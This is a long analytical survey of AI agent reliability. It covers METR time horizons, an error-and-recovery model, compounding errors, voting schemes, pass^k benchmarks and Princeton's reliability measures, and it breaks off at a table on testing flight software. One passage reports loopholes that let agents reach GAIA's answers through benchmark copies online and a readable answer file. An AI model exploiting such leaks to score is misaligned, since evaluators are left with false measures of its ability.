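In METR's original paper, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and better logical reasoning and tool use. On this account, error recovery is one of the main things the chart has been measuring.

The evidence comes from a sample of failed runs, 31 by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, sorted by cause. GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its failures, and o1 in only 2. In one run, a GPT-4 model put a misplaced backslash into a Python file, tried many times to fix it, and gave up. A later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got into similar trouble by inserting code in the wrong place, but eventually rewrote the whole file from scratch.

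The same reading also showed how tool-call syntax had improved. GPT-3 wrote calls in the wrong format even after the scaffold reminded it of the right one. GPT-4o could write valid calls but sometimes used a separate command to write each line of a script. By early 2025, the best models generally used METR's tools without trouble.

These samples are small, and they show the causes of failures, not how often each kind of mistake occurred. The two sets of failures also come from different tasks, since o1 solved more of the easy ones. METR's explanation is still plausible for that period, because an agent that repeats a broken command until its budget runs out is unlikely to have a long horizon. Further progress in recovery may not have the same effect.

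### A model of errors and recovery

A simple formula can test both claims. Let c be the chance that the agent can do a task at all, n the number of tool calls the task takes, q the chance of an error on each call, and r the chance that the agent recovers from an error. If any error it doesn't recover from ruins the run, each call does lasting damage with probability q(1-r), and

success = c·(1 - q(1-r))^n

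If an agent understands half of its tasks (c = 0.5), each task takes 200 calls, and 2% of calls go wrong, the agent makes four errors per run on average. With a recovery rate of 90%, the second factor is 0.998^200, or 0.67, and the agent succeeds 33.5% of the time. Raising the recovery rate to 99% raises its success rate to 48%.

This gain raises the log-odds of success from -0.686 to -0.078, an increase of 0.607. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time, so the horizon lengthens by 0.607/0.6, or 1.01 doublings.

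| Recovery rate | Success rate over all tasks | 50% horizon, relative to the first row | Failure rate on tasks the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33.5% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 99% | 48.0% | 2.0 | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 49.8% | 2.2 | 0.4% |

Raising the recovery rate from 90% to 99% doubles the horizon, as METR's explanation would predict. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the horizon by only 8.5%, although failures on the tasks the agent can do fall about tenfold. By then almost all the remaining failures come from the half of the tasks the agent doesn't understand. Even perfect recovery would lengthen the 99% agent's horizon by only 9.5%.

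A change of 8.5% would be too small to notice on METR's chart. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a March 2026 correction to METR's fitting program that moved the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By the formula for comparing two agents, distinguishing success rates of 48.0% and 49.8% would take about 12,600 runs of each agent, with every run on a fresh task. If the tester used only tasks that the agent can do, about 260 runs of each would be enough.

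Clean syntax and recovery are interchangeable in the formula because only the product q(1-r) matters. Cutting invalid calls from 2% to 0.2% has the same effect as raising the recovery rate from 90% to 99%.

The conversion to horizons makes the simplifying assumption that better recovery helps equally at every task length. In a fuller model, longer tasks take more calls and are also harder to understand. Suppose the agent makes 25 calls per hour of human time, and c follows a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 that reaches 50% at eight hours. The 50% horizon is then 4 hours 27 minutes with 90% recovery, 7 hours 20 minutes with 99%, and 7 hours 56 minutes with 99.9%. The first improvement lengthens the horizon by 65% instead of doubling it, and the second lengthens it by 8%.

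In this version, the second improvement would barely change a 99% horizon either. The horizon rises from 1.9 minutes to 2.3 with the first improvement and to 2.4 with the second, because tasks that short take only about one call, and failures to understand the task outnumber bad calls. Detecting the tenfold drop in failures would require separating out the tasks the agent can do, which means running each task repeatedly.

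A recovery gain that doesn't show up in the horizon figure on this year's tasks can still show up on longer ones, provided that the number of calls grows with the length of the task. If tasks near an agent's horizon took 2,000 calls instead of 200, the agent with 99% recovery would fail a third of the tasks it understood, and moving to 99.9% would double its horizon.

### How much real agents had left to gain

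Whether a real agent resembles the first or second row of the table depends on how many of its failures are slips. GPT-5's results allow a rough estimate. Of the tasks near its horizon, it always solved about a third, sometimes solved another third, and never solved the rest. Suppose it succeeded half the time on the tasks it sometimes solved, all its failures there were slips, and it was incapable of the tasks it never solved. Eliminating the slips would then have raised its success rate from 50% to 67%, which would multiply its horizon by 2.2 at a slope of 0.6.

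In August 2025, better reliability could still have substantially lengthened a leading agent's horizon. If Beth Barnes is right that agents now either always succeed or always fail at almost any given task, much less of that gain remains. METR's explanation and the hidden-gain argument would then both be correct, but for different periods.

The argument shows only that a large gain *could* be invisible, not that one has occurred. Princeton HAL's *Key Findings* reports that agents' reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while their accuracy rose steadily.

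### Gains that disappear before the score

METR's way of testing agents hides some improvements that the formula doesn't cover, the simplest being a reduction in wasted work. An agent that writes an invalid call, reads the error message and fixes the call gets the same score as one that wrote it correctly the first time. If each of the four errors in a run leads to five extra calls, the agent wastes 20 calls per run, and cutting its errors tenfold saves 18 of them. This makes the agent cheaper and faster to use but doesn't change its score.

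Wasted calls could cause failures by using up the agent's budget, but METR sets generous limits. Kwa and colleagues found that most models stopped improving long before they reached the maximum amount of text they could process. More than 80% of successful runs also cost less than a tenth as much as a human expert would have, which left plenty of room for retries.

Testers also fix some of these problems themselves. While METR is choosing a scaffold on its practice tasks, it makes changes to deal with spurious failures. If a model keeps putting a tool's arguments in the wrong order, the tester can rewrite the instructions or make the scaffold accept either order. This is sensible when the aim is to find out what a model is capable of. But if the next model makes no such mistakes, the two may get the same score even though the newer one is better at calling tools.

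For example, Kwa and colleagues gave o1 and its preview version a different scaffold because both seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. For o1 they used Triframe, in which the model drafts a plan, proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and then scores all six twice on a scale from -2 to 2. Triframe runs the command with the highest average. A bad command runs only if it outscores five alternatives, so the scaffold lowers the measured error rate. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks on this sort of tuning for o1, and about as much for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

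A user who connects the same model to a plain scaffold gets none of this help. For that user, comparing models by horizon understates the reliability of a model that needs no repairs relative to one that does.

Short tasks leave little room for improvement. On METR's 66 single-step questions, every model from GPT-4 onwards in the original study scored between 97% and 100%. Kwa and colleagues ran those questions with a simple prompt instead of the full agent scaffold, so better tool calls could hardly have affected the results. Slightly longer tasks involve only a few tool calls. If a task takes four calls, an agent that gets 2% of calls wrong and recovers from 90% of those errors will fail 0.8% of the time because of bad calls. Over six runs of each of METR's 82 tasks under four minutes, that is about four failures in 492 runs. Raising the recovery rate to 99% would reduce that to less than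 one.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* argues that tasks under four minutes tell METR almost nothing about a strong agent. Opus 4.6 succeeds on 94% of tasks that take 16 minutes to about an hour, so its near-perfect record on the shorter ones is unsurprising. But with METR's two-parameter curve, removing the few failures on short tasks can lower the headline horizon, as it did for Opus 4.6. An agent could therefore appear to get worse when its only change was to stop making careless mistakes on short tasks.

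### Tasks on which every step must be right

The hidden-gain argument relies on c being well below 1. If the agent understands every task, there is no ceiling, and each reduction in errors lengthens the horizon in full. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out this case. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, never corrects itself, and must get every step right, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

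H = ln(s)/ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. This is Ord's half-life model with steps in place of minutes, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete. Going from 99% to 99.5% per step therefore doubles that length, even though the gain looks tiny on a benchmark of short questions. Sinha and colleagues used this to argue that slowing progress on short benchmarks can be an illusion.

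They tested real models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between -99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. At 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

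When Sinha and colleagues tested each skill alone, the models could look up numbers and add them almost perfectly. Much of the difficulty was keeping the running total correct while also looking up and adding numbers.

Accuracy also fell as the run went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. A longer conversation might be harder to process, or the models' earlier mistakes might be causing new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's past answers with invented histories containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect, so length alone did them little harm. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely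 way, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

Larger models still became less accurate after earlier errors, but models that reason at length before answering did not. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate on turn 100 whether their previous answers were all wrong or all correct. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may explain the result. Training with rewards for correct results may also have made them less likely to continue a pattern.

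In another test, the models had to add up as many numbers as possible in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120. Without reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond about six numbers. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result implies about one error in 9,750 steps. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date, but the gap between models that looked similar on short benchmarks supports the point about compounding.

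Invalid output was a minor problem in these experiments. About a tenth of answers broke the required format, and Qwen3-8B broke it more often because it wrote out the addition in the space reserved for the final number. A stricter scaffold could have forced it to format its answers correctly, but those answers would probably have been wrong. Turning reasoning on nearly eliminated the format errors.

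An agent on a real task can go back and fix a file, but in this task any run with a wrong total counts as a failure. To see whether errors also lead to more errors in more realistic settings, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning was present in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistance, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on the household simulation ALFWorld. They warn that judging which steps in those runs were correct is subjective.

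### A million steps without an error

Catching a model's errors from outside can also lengthen runs, without changing the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one error per thousand moves has practically no chance of completing it.

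Their system, called MAKER, gives every move to a fresh copy of a small model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. Each copy sees only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. It replies with the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes on to the next copy. For each move MAKER keeps collecting answers until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case, the winning answer is right with probability

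1/(1 + ((1-p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and a lead of two votes, about one move in a million would be wrong, and MAKER would complete the puzzle 35% of the time. A lead of three votes would reduce the error rate to about one in a billion and raise the chance of finishing to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER solved the puzzle without an error.

The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only one or two more votes per step. This works because each copy handles a single step. If each had to produce a long sequence of moves, two copies would rarely agree on all of them, and the computation needed to reach a decision would grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

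Meyerson and colleagues' handling of malformed answers is directly relevant to tool-call syntax. In early tests, they used a program that repaired common formatting errors, as many agent scaffolds do. In the full run, they discarded malformed answers and asked again. They also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Malformed answers and overly long ones were both signs that the model had become confused.

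Discarding these answers barely changed the average error rate, because there were few of them. It helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been one or two such moves in the entire puzzle, but there were many more with the repair program and a high length limit. Voting can't correct a mistake that most copies make, so these shared errors were the main danger. One move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

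If confusion causes both bad syntax and bad decisions, a scaffold that silently repairs the syntax may hide a useful warning. Training a model to write valid calls could also leave the bad decisions in place and make them harder to detect.

Sinha and colleagues also tried voting, but it helped only slightly. Their copies of the model all read the same long history, including past errors, so they were likely to make the same mistakes. MAKER's copies started without that history, from a position that earlier votes had checked, which probably explains why voting helped more there.

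MAKER's success is weak evidence of how often an agent would complete an ordinary million-step project. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, every move had one correct answer, and the task divided into steps of equal size. In terms of the recovery formula, they set c to 1 and used votes to push q towards zero. They consider it an open question which important tasks people can break down this way, and they leave to later work the harder job of having models find the strategy themselves.

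### Failures that accumulate during a run

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) reports on 10,664 runs by nine models, from a one-billion-parameter version of Llama to DeepSeek-V3. In three of the four kinds of task, the agent tracked account balances, variables or edits to a text. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain of links, making a tool call at each link to find the next, so it couldn't plan the route in advance.

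On the chain task, seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links. With 16 links, no model succeeded more than a third of the time. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell from 100% at four links to 87% at eight and 13% at 16, so a test that stopped at four links would have missed the decline.

Mittal also found that in long runs, the average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered.

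Accuracy can fall over a run without the hazard rate rising. If the agent miscalculates a balance at step 10 and never corrects it, steps 11 to 30 may all be wrong as a result, even if the chance of a *first* error is the same at every step. Mittal's finding is therefore better evidence of poor recovery than of a rising hazard. It doesn't contradict the declining hazards that Hamilton fitted to METR's data, which concern the first fatal failure across tasks of different lengths.

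Some of Mittal's other numbers warrant caution. The success rates on the chain task are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs for each model and length. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 7% of the time with four links but 33% of the time with 16, although accumulating errors should make longer chains less likely to succeed. Mittal also combines an average reliability of 61% per step with the compounding formula to project a success rate of 42% on eight-step tasks, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. The projection may be an average over models and tasks that differ widely, in which case the few that rarely fail would raise it, as easy tasks do in Zhao's mixtures.

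The two studies of accumulating errors also got opposite results from a common remedy, shortening the history a model sees. When Sinha and colleagues showed models only the most recent turns, accuracy improved because there were fewer old mistakes to copy. When Mittal shortened the history, success fell faster as tasks got longer. In Sinha's running-total task, a model needs only the latest total from the past, while Mittal's agents may have lost working notes they still needed. In a long software task, it is hard to know in advance which parts of the history are safe to delete.

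### Invalid calls and recovery in 2026

Applying the recovery formula to a real agent requires values for q and r, and 2026 studies provide only partial ones. Mittal found that 21% of runs contained at least one output the scaffold couldn't read as a valid action, and that this share rose as tasks got longer. If a typical run had 16 turns and the bad outputs were independent, about 1.5% of turns would produce one, close to the 2% in the example. Most of the nine models tested were old or small by 2026 standards, so the rate for a leading agent in late 2026 is probably lower.

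*Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover*, a study by the data company Snorkel AI, examines recovery more directly. The company collected 1,805 runs by eight leading models of early 2026 on 99 tasks. A language model identified about 4,000 errors in these runs and labelled each by type, whether it was fatal, and whether the agent recovered. That is an average of 2.2 errors per run, a little over half the four in the worked example.

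The formula needs labels like these, but they are biased toward errors that the agent corrected. Those errors are easy to find because the agent usually mentions them. If the agent misreads something and doesn't notice, the run contains no such mention, and the labelling model may miss the error for the same reason the agent did. Recovery rates from labelled runs are therefore likely to be too high.

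### What per-step rates miss

A single error rate and a single recovery rate don't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. Suppose 2% of an agent's calls are invalid, and it recovers from 99.9% of them because the scaffold reports each one. Another 0.1% of its calls are based on a misunderstanding that produces no error message, and it recovers from only a fifth of those. Over 200 calls, it fails 15.1% of the tasks it is able to do. Eliminating every invalid call would lower that to 14.8%, while halving the silent errors would lower it to 8.1%. But eliminating invalid calls would reduce the total error rate per call far more, so reporting that rate would favor the less useful change.

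Some failures can't be traced to a particular tool call. Half of the o1 failures that Kwa and colleagues read came from abandoning the task too early, by submitting a nonsensical or unchecked answer. Every call in such a run can be valid and sensible. Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents had trouble when a task gave them no feedback on whether their work was correct, in which case there is no error message to recover from.

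The number of calls also varies between agents. An agent that writes a script in one call has fewer chances to go wrong than one that adds it line by line, even if both have the same error rate per call. Halving the number of calls has about the same effect on success as halving the error rate. An agent that checks its work makes more calls, and therefore more errors, but finishes with a better result. Comparing agents by their errors per call would not penalise them for making wasteful calls or for never checking their work.

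Testers could measure recovery more directly by planting errors, as Sinha and colleagues did with false histories. They might corrupt a file halfway through a run, or have a tool return an outdated figure, and count how often the agent notices. Distinguishing a recovery rate of 99% from one of 99.9% would take about 1,060 planted errors per agent, the same sample size needed to distinguish success rates of 99% and 99.9%. Testers could plant several errors in one run if the errors didn't interfere with each other. They would also know where every planted error was, including the silent ones. But an agent may be better at spotting planted errors than its own, since its own come from beliefs it still holds.

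## Benchmarks that repeat every task: pass^k and the Princeton reliability measures

Some benchmarks run every task several times to measure how often an agent fails a task it has solved before. Many report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k separate runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. People easily confuse it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.

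The older measure, pass@k, suits work such as programming, where a tester can check many attempts and keep one that passes. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer needs the right result the first time. If p_i is an agent's success rate on task i, then

pass^k = average of p_i^k

pass@k = average of 1 - (1-p_i)^k

When k = 1, pass^k and pass@k both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises, unless the agent always gets the same result on each task.

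Suppose two agents each solve an average of 60% of a set of 100 tasks. The steady agent always solves the same 60 tasks and fails the other 40. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task on every run.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one run | 60% | 60% |
| pass^8 | 60% | 1.7% |
| pass@8 | 60% | 99.9% |

The erratic agent is the better choice only for someone who can check the results and retry.

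A tester has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. The obvious method is to raise the observed share of successes to the power k, but this gives answers that are too high on average. For a task with s successes in n runs, Yao and colleagues use

C(s,k)/C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The top line counts the choices that contain only successes, so the ratio is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%, whereas squaring 80% gives 64%. The formula requires at least k runs of each task. With exactly k runs, a task on which the agent succeeds seven times out of eight contributes nothing to pass^8.

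### GPT-4o as a customer service agent

In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a customer, played by GPT-4, and uses tools to look up and change records. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a policy document that the agent must follow. For example, a retail customer can exchange items from a delivered order only once. Because each task has one correct outcome, a program can score a run by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the agent's replies contain the required facts. The customer's wording changes from run to run, so repeated runs test how well the agent handles the same request in different conversations.

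OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest score in 2024, with 61% on single retail runs and 35% on single airline runs. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was under 25%. It would have been 2% if GPT-4o had been equally likely to succeed on every task, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks. GPT-4o was therefore between the steady agent and the erratic one, as GPT-5 later was on METR's tasks.

The notation still causes mistakes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives GPT-4o's result as 25% "pass@8", but an agent that succeeds on 61% of single runs can't have a pass@8 below 61%.

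Faulty tasks caused some of the failures in τ-bench. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail runs and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. The problems were more serious in the airline tasks, where an audit cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 24 of the 50. Random faults lower pass^k more than they lower an ordinary success rate. If the simulated customer's mistakes ruined 1% of runs, a perfect agent would score 99% on single runs but only 92% on pass^8. The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025), so the customer has more ways to spoil a run.

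### Repeated runs on longer tasks

Tasks in τ-bench take a person minutes. To study how reliability changes with task length, Khanal and colleagues built 396 tasks, divided equally among four ranges of estimated human time, the longest being two hours or more. A third of the tasks involve programming, a third web research, and a third document processing. Each of ten open-weight models attempted every task three times with each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs.

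| Success on single runs, basic scaffold | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |

A ranking based on short tasks would have been misleading for long ones, because GLM-4.5 Air came first on the shortest tasks but fourth on the longest.

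Khanal and colleagues define their "reliability decay curve" as pass^k at each task length, but the results they report by length are single-run success rates and partial credit for completed subtasks. The decline in the table is therefore the same kind that METR measures. It doesn't show whether the models became less consistent from run to run on long tasks or failed a larger share of them every time.

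The type of work affected scores at least as much as its length. Between the shortest and longest tasks, average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. One reason is that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

This also complicates the finding that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. For Qwen3 30B, Khanal and colleagues predict a 33% success rate on long tasks by assuming they are about four times as long as short ones. The measured rate was 22%. The difference in length is much larger in human time. If a one-hour task were equivalent to twelve five-minute tasks in a row, a 76% success rate on each would give 4% on the whole. The ten models averaged 50.5% on tasks in that range, so their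 success fell far more slowly with human time than a constant hazard rate would predict.

Khanal and colleagues also compare how much success rates vary between tasks in the two longer ranges and in the two shorter ones. For the four strongest models, the variance was more than twice as high on the longer tasks, which they interpret as a sign of capability. But the change follows almost entirely from the average success rates. If a model either always solves or never solves each task, the variance is x(1-x), where x is its average success rate. DeepSeek V3 averaged 93.3% on the shorter tasks and 83.2% on the longer ones, so by this formula its variance should grow by a factor of 2.2. The measured factor was 2.5. For the seven strongest models, the formula comes within about 15% of the published figures, so the measure adds little information beyond the averages.

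The comparison of two scaffolds is more useful. One let the model write notes to itself, which it then saw on every later turn. On tasks of half an hour or more, these notes lowered partial credit for six of the ten models and raised it for none. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the steps the notes used up and the reading they added. These results, together with the conflicting results on shortened histories from Sinha and Mittal, suggest that changing what an agent remembers doesn't dependably make it more reliable.

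### Four properties besides accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton use a broader definition of reliability, taken from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They divide it into four properties.

| Property | What it covers | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money | Five runs of each task |
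| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results and is higher on its successes than on its failures | The agent rates its own confidence after finishing |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are | A language model reviews each run |

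The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps. The other was the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench in which the audit had found no errors. To test robustness, they gave tools a 20% chance of failing and wrote five rewordings of each instruction.

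Over 24 months, accuracy climbed but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but many did worse when the same instruction was worded differently. Newer models' confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

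Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* contains the final results, including those for newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both were more accurate than their predecessors, but neither was more reliable on GAIA. The update also closed three loopholes that had let agents reach GAIA's answers, including copies of the benchmark online and a file containing the correct answer in a directory the agent could read. The tracker doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026.

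The update also corrected the formula for outcome consistency, the part of the score closest to pass^k. For each task, it is now

(2p - 1)^2

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if two differ. The old formula gave zero to every task with mixed results.

### How often a success fails to repeat

An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score on it. On Princeton's leaderboard, the least accurate agent (16.7%) has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.85 of the most accurate agent (80.0%). Before the update, a missing software component made agents fail every GAIA task with an Excel file, and those failures would have counted as perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models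 vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Some of the small models' consistency may also come from failing the same tasks every time.

Other parts of the score had little room to improve. For example, the least accurate agent has a perfect score for coping with tool failures. Partly for this reason, overall reliability on the leaderboard ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. Comparing how fast the two have risen is therefore misleading, because an agent that can do almost nothing starts at 0.69 for reliability and near zero for accuracy.

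The leaderboard's figures can be used to estimate how often an agent fails a task that it completed in another run, which is closer to what a user needs. If p is the true success rate on a task, the chance of a success followed by a failure is p(1-p). Averaged over tasks, this is about (1-C)/3.2, where C is the outcome consistency. The divisor would be 4 with unlimited runs, but with five runs the measured variation is a fifth too low. Dividing the average by the agent's accuracy gives the failure rate after a success.

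| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Failure rate after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 37% |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 35% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 28% |
| 49.9% | 0.67 | 21% |
| 66.5% | 0.69 | 15% |
| 79.1% | 0.81 | 7.5% |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 6% |
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 5% |

By this measure, agents have become much more reliable. On tasks they have already solved once, the weakest agents fail more than a third of the time, and the strongest fail 5% to 8% of the time. This measure also reflects the reliability that unattended work requires more closely than Princeton's overall score does.

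However, the calculation compares agents on a fixed set of tasks. As agents improve, fewer of those tasks are near the limit of their ability, so their results become more repeatable. A user who gave each new agent harder work would see less improvement in repeatability, or none.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability ensures reliability only near perfect accuracy, so reliability should be measured separately. In the table, accuracy and reliability seem closely linked well below that level, although agents with about the same accuracy can still differ in reliability. Of the two agents near 50% accuracy, one fails after a success 21% of the time and the other 28%. The gap between the two agents near 79% is smaller and could be due to chance, since one of the benchmarks has only 26 tasks.

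### Easy questions with small variations

Some of an agent's failures on GAIA are slips, and others are on questions beyond its ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) largely removes the second kind by using questions that most people find easy. For example, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture with no steam rising from them, or list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

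Humanity's First Exam, which Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and calculated a version of pass^4 for whole families, which requires a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on single tries but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

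Repetition alone would produce most of this drop. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent tries gets all four right 89% of the time. The five best models got at least one answer right in every family, so nearly all of their errors were failures to do something they could do. The difference was much larger for weaker models. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the least consistent scored only 18.6% on the strict measure, although all 12 got at least one answer right in 98.5% of families or more.

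Models fail at easy questions in general less often than these figures suggest. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, which excluded the many questions that models always answer correctly. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A company whose agent works only with text files would therefore learn little from the overall score.

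### The hidden-gain argument

According to the hidden-gain argument, an agent's failures could fall tenfold while its time horizon barely changed. Princeton's main finding is the reverse, which counts against the idea that such a gain went unnoticed between 2024 and mid-2026. The recalculated figures also count against it. They show a large gain in reliability, but accuracy rose too, so anyone tracking accuracy would have noticed the progress.

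The next gain could be harder to see in the accuracy column. The agent with 79.0% accuracy fails 5% of the time after a success. If it fails equally often on every task it can do, it can do about 83% of the tasks. Cutting its failures on those tasks from 5% to 0.5% would raise its accuracy only from 79% to just under 83%. By the formula for comparing two agents, detecting that change would take about 1,700 independent runs of each. Princeton's five runs of 191 tasks give only 955 per agent, and they aren't independent. Accuracy could therefore fail to reveal a tenfold drop in these failures, though the failure rate after a success would show it clearly.

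Such a gain would be easy to see on Humanity's First Exam. The best models can already do almost everything on it, so cutting errors tenfold would raise a single-try score from 97% to 99.7%.

### Too few runs for three nines

None of these benchmarks repeats a long task enough times to show that an agent succeeds at it 99.9% of the time, even if every run succeeds.

| Benchmark | Runs per task | Success rate that a perfect record on one task supports, with 95% confidence |
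|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, for pass^8 | 8 | 69% |
| Princeton | 5 | 55% |
| Humanity's First Exam, for pass^4 | 4 | 47% |
| *Beyond pass@1* | 3 | 37% |

Reporting pass^k doesn't reduce the number of runs required, and a score for a small k is little guide to the score for a large one. For the company with the nightly billing job, a useful figure would be pass^365, the chance of a whole year without a failure. That is 69% for an agent with a 99.9% success rate and 3% for one with a 99% success rate. Their pass^8 scores are much closer, at 99% and 92%.

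Pooling runs across tasks gives larger samples. In *Beyond pass@1*, each model made 297 runs on the longest tasks with each scaffold, nearly the 299 runs without a failure that would support a claim of 99% reliability. These runs can't support that claim, because no model scored above 83% on those tasks and three runs of the same task are not independent. The other benchmarks use much shorter tasks. An agent in τ-bench can take at most 30 actions, and Humanity's First Exam consists of single questions without tools.

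Showing that an agent falls short of 99.9% reliability takes far fewer runs than showing that it reaches that level. If an agent fails 5% of the time on tasks it has already solved, a few hundred runs are enough to show that it is not 99.9% reliable on all of them. It may still almost never fail on some of those tasks.

Khanal and colleagues could look for such tasks cheaply, because their runs cost about half a cent each. They could pick a two-hour task on which a model succeeded three times out of three and run it 2,995 more times for about $15. Even if long tasks cost ten times the average, the test would cost $150, compared with about $60,000 in model fees for the billing job. However, the programs that score the tasks would have to be almost free of errors.

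## Flight software and driverless cars: proving very low failure rates

Engineers were trying to prove very low failure rates long before AI agents existed. The requirement most often quoted for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

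### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to verify by testing that a flight system fails on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing.

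| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
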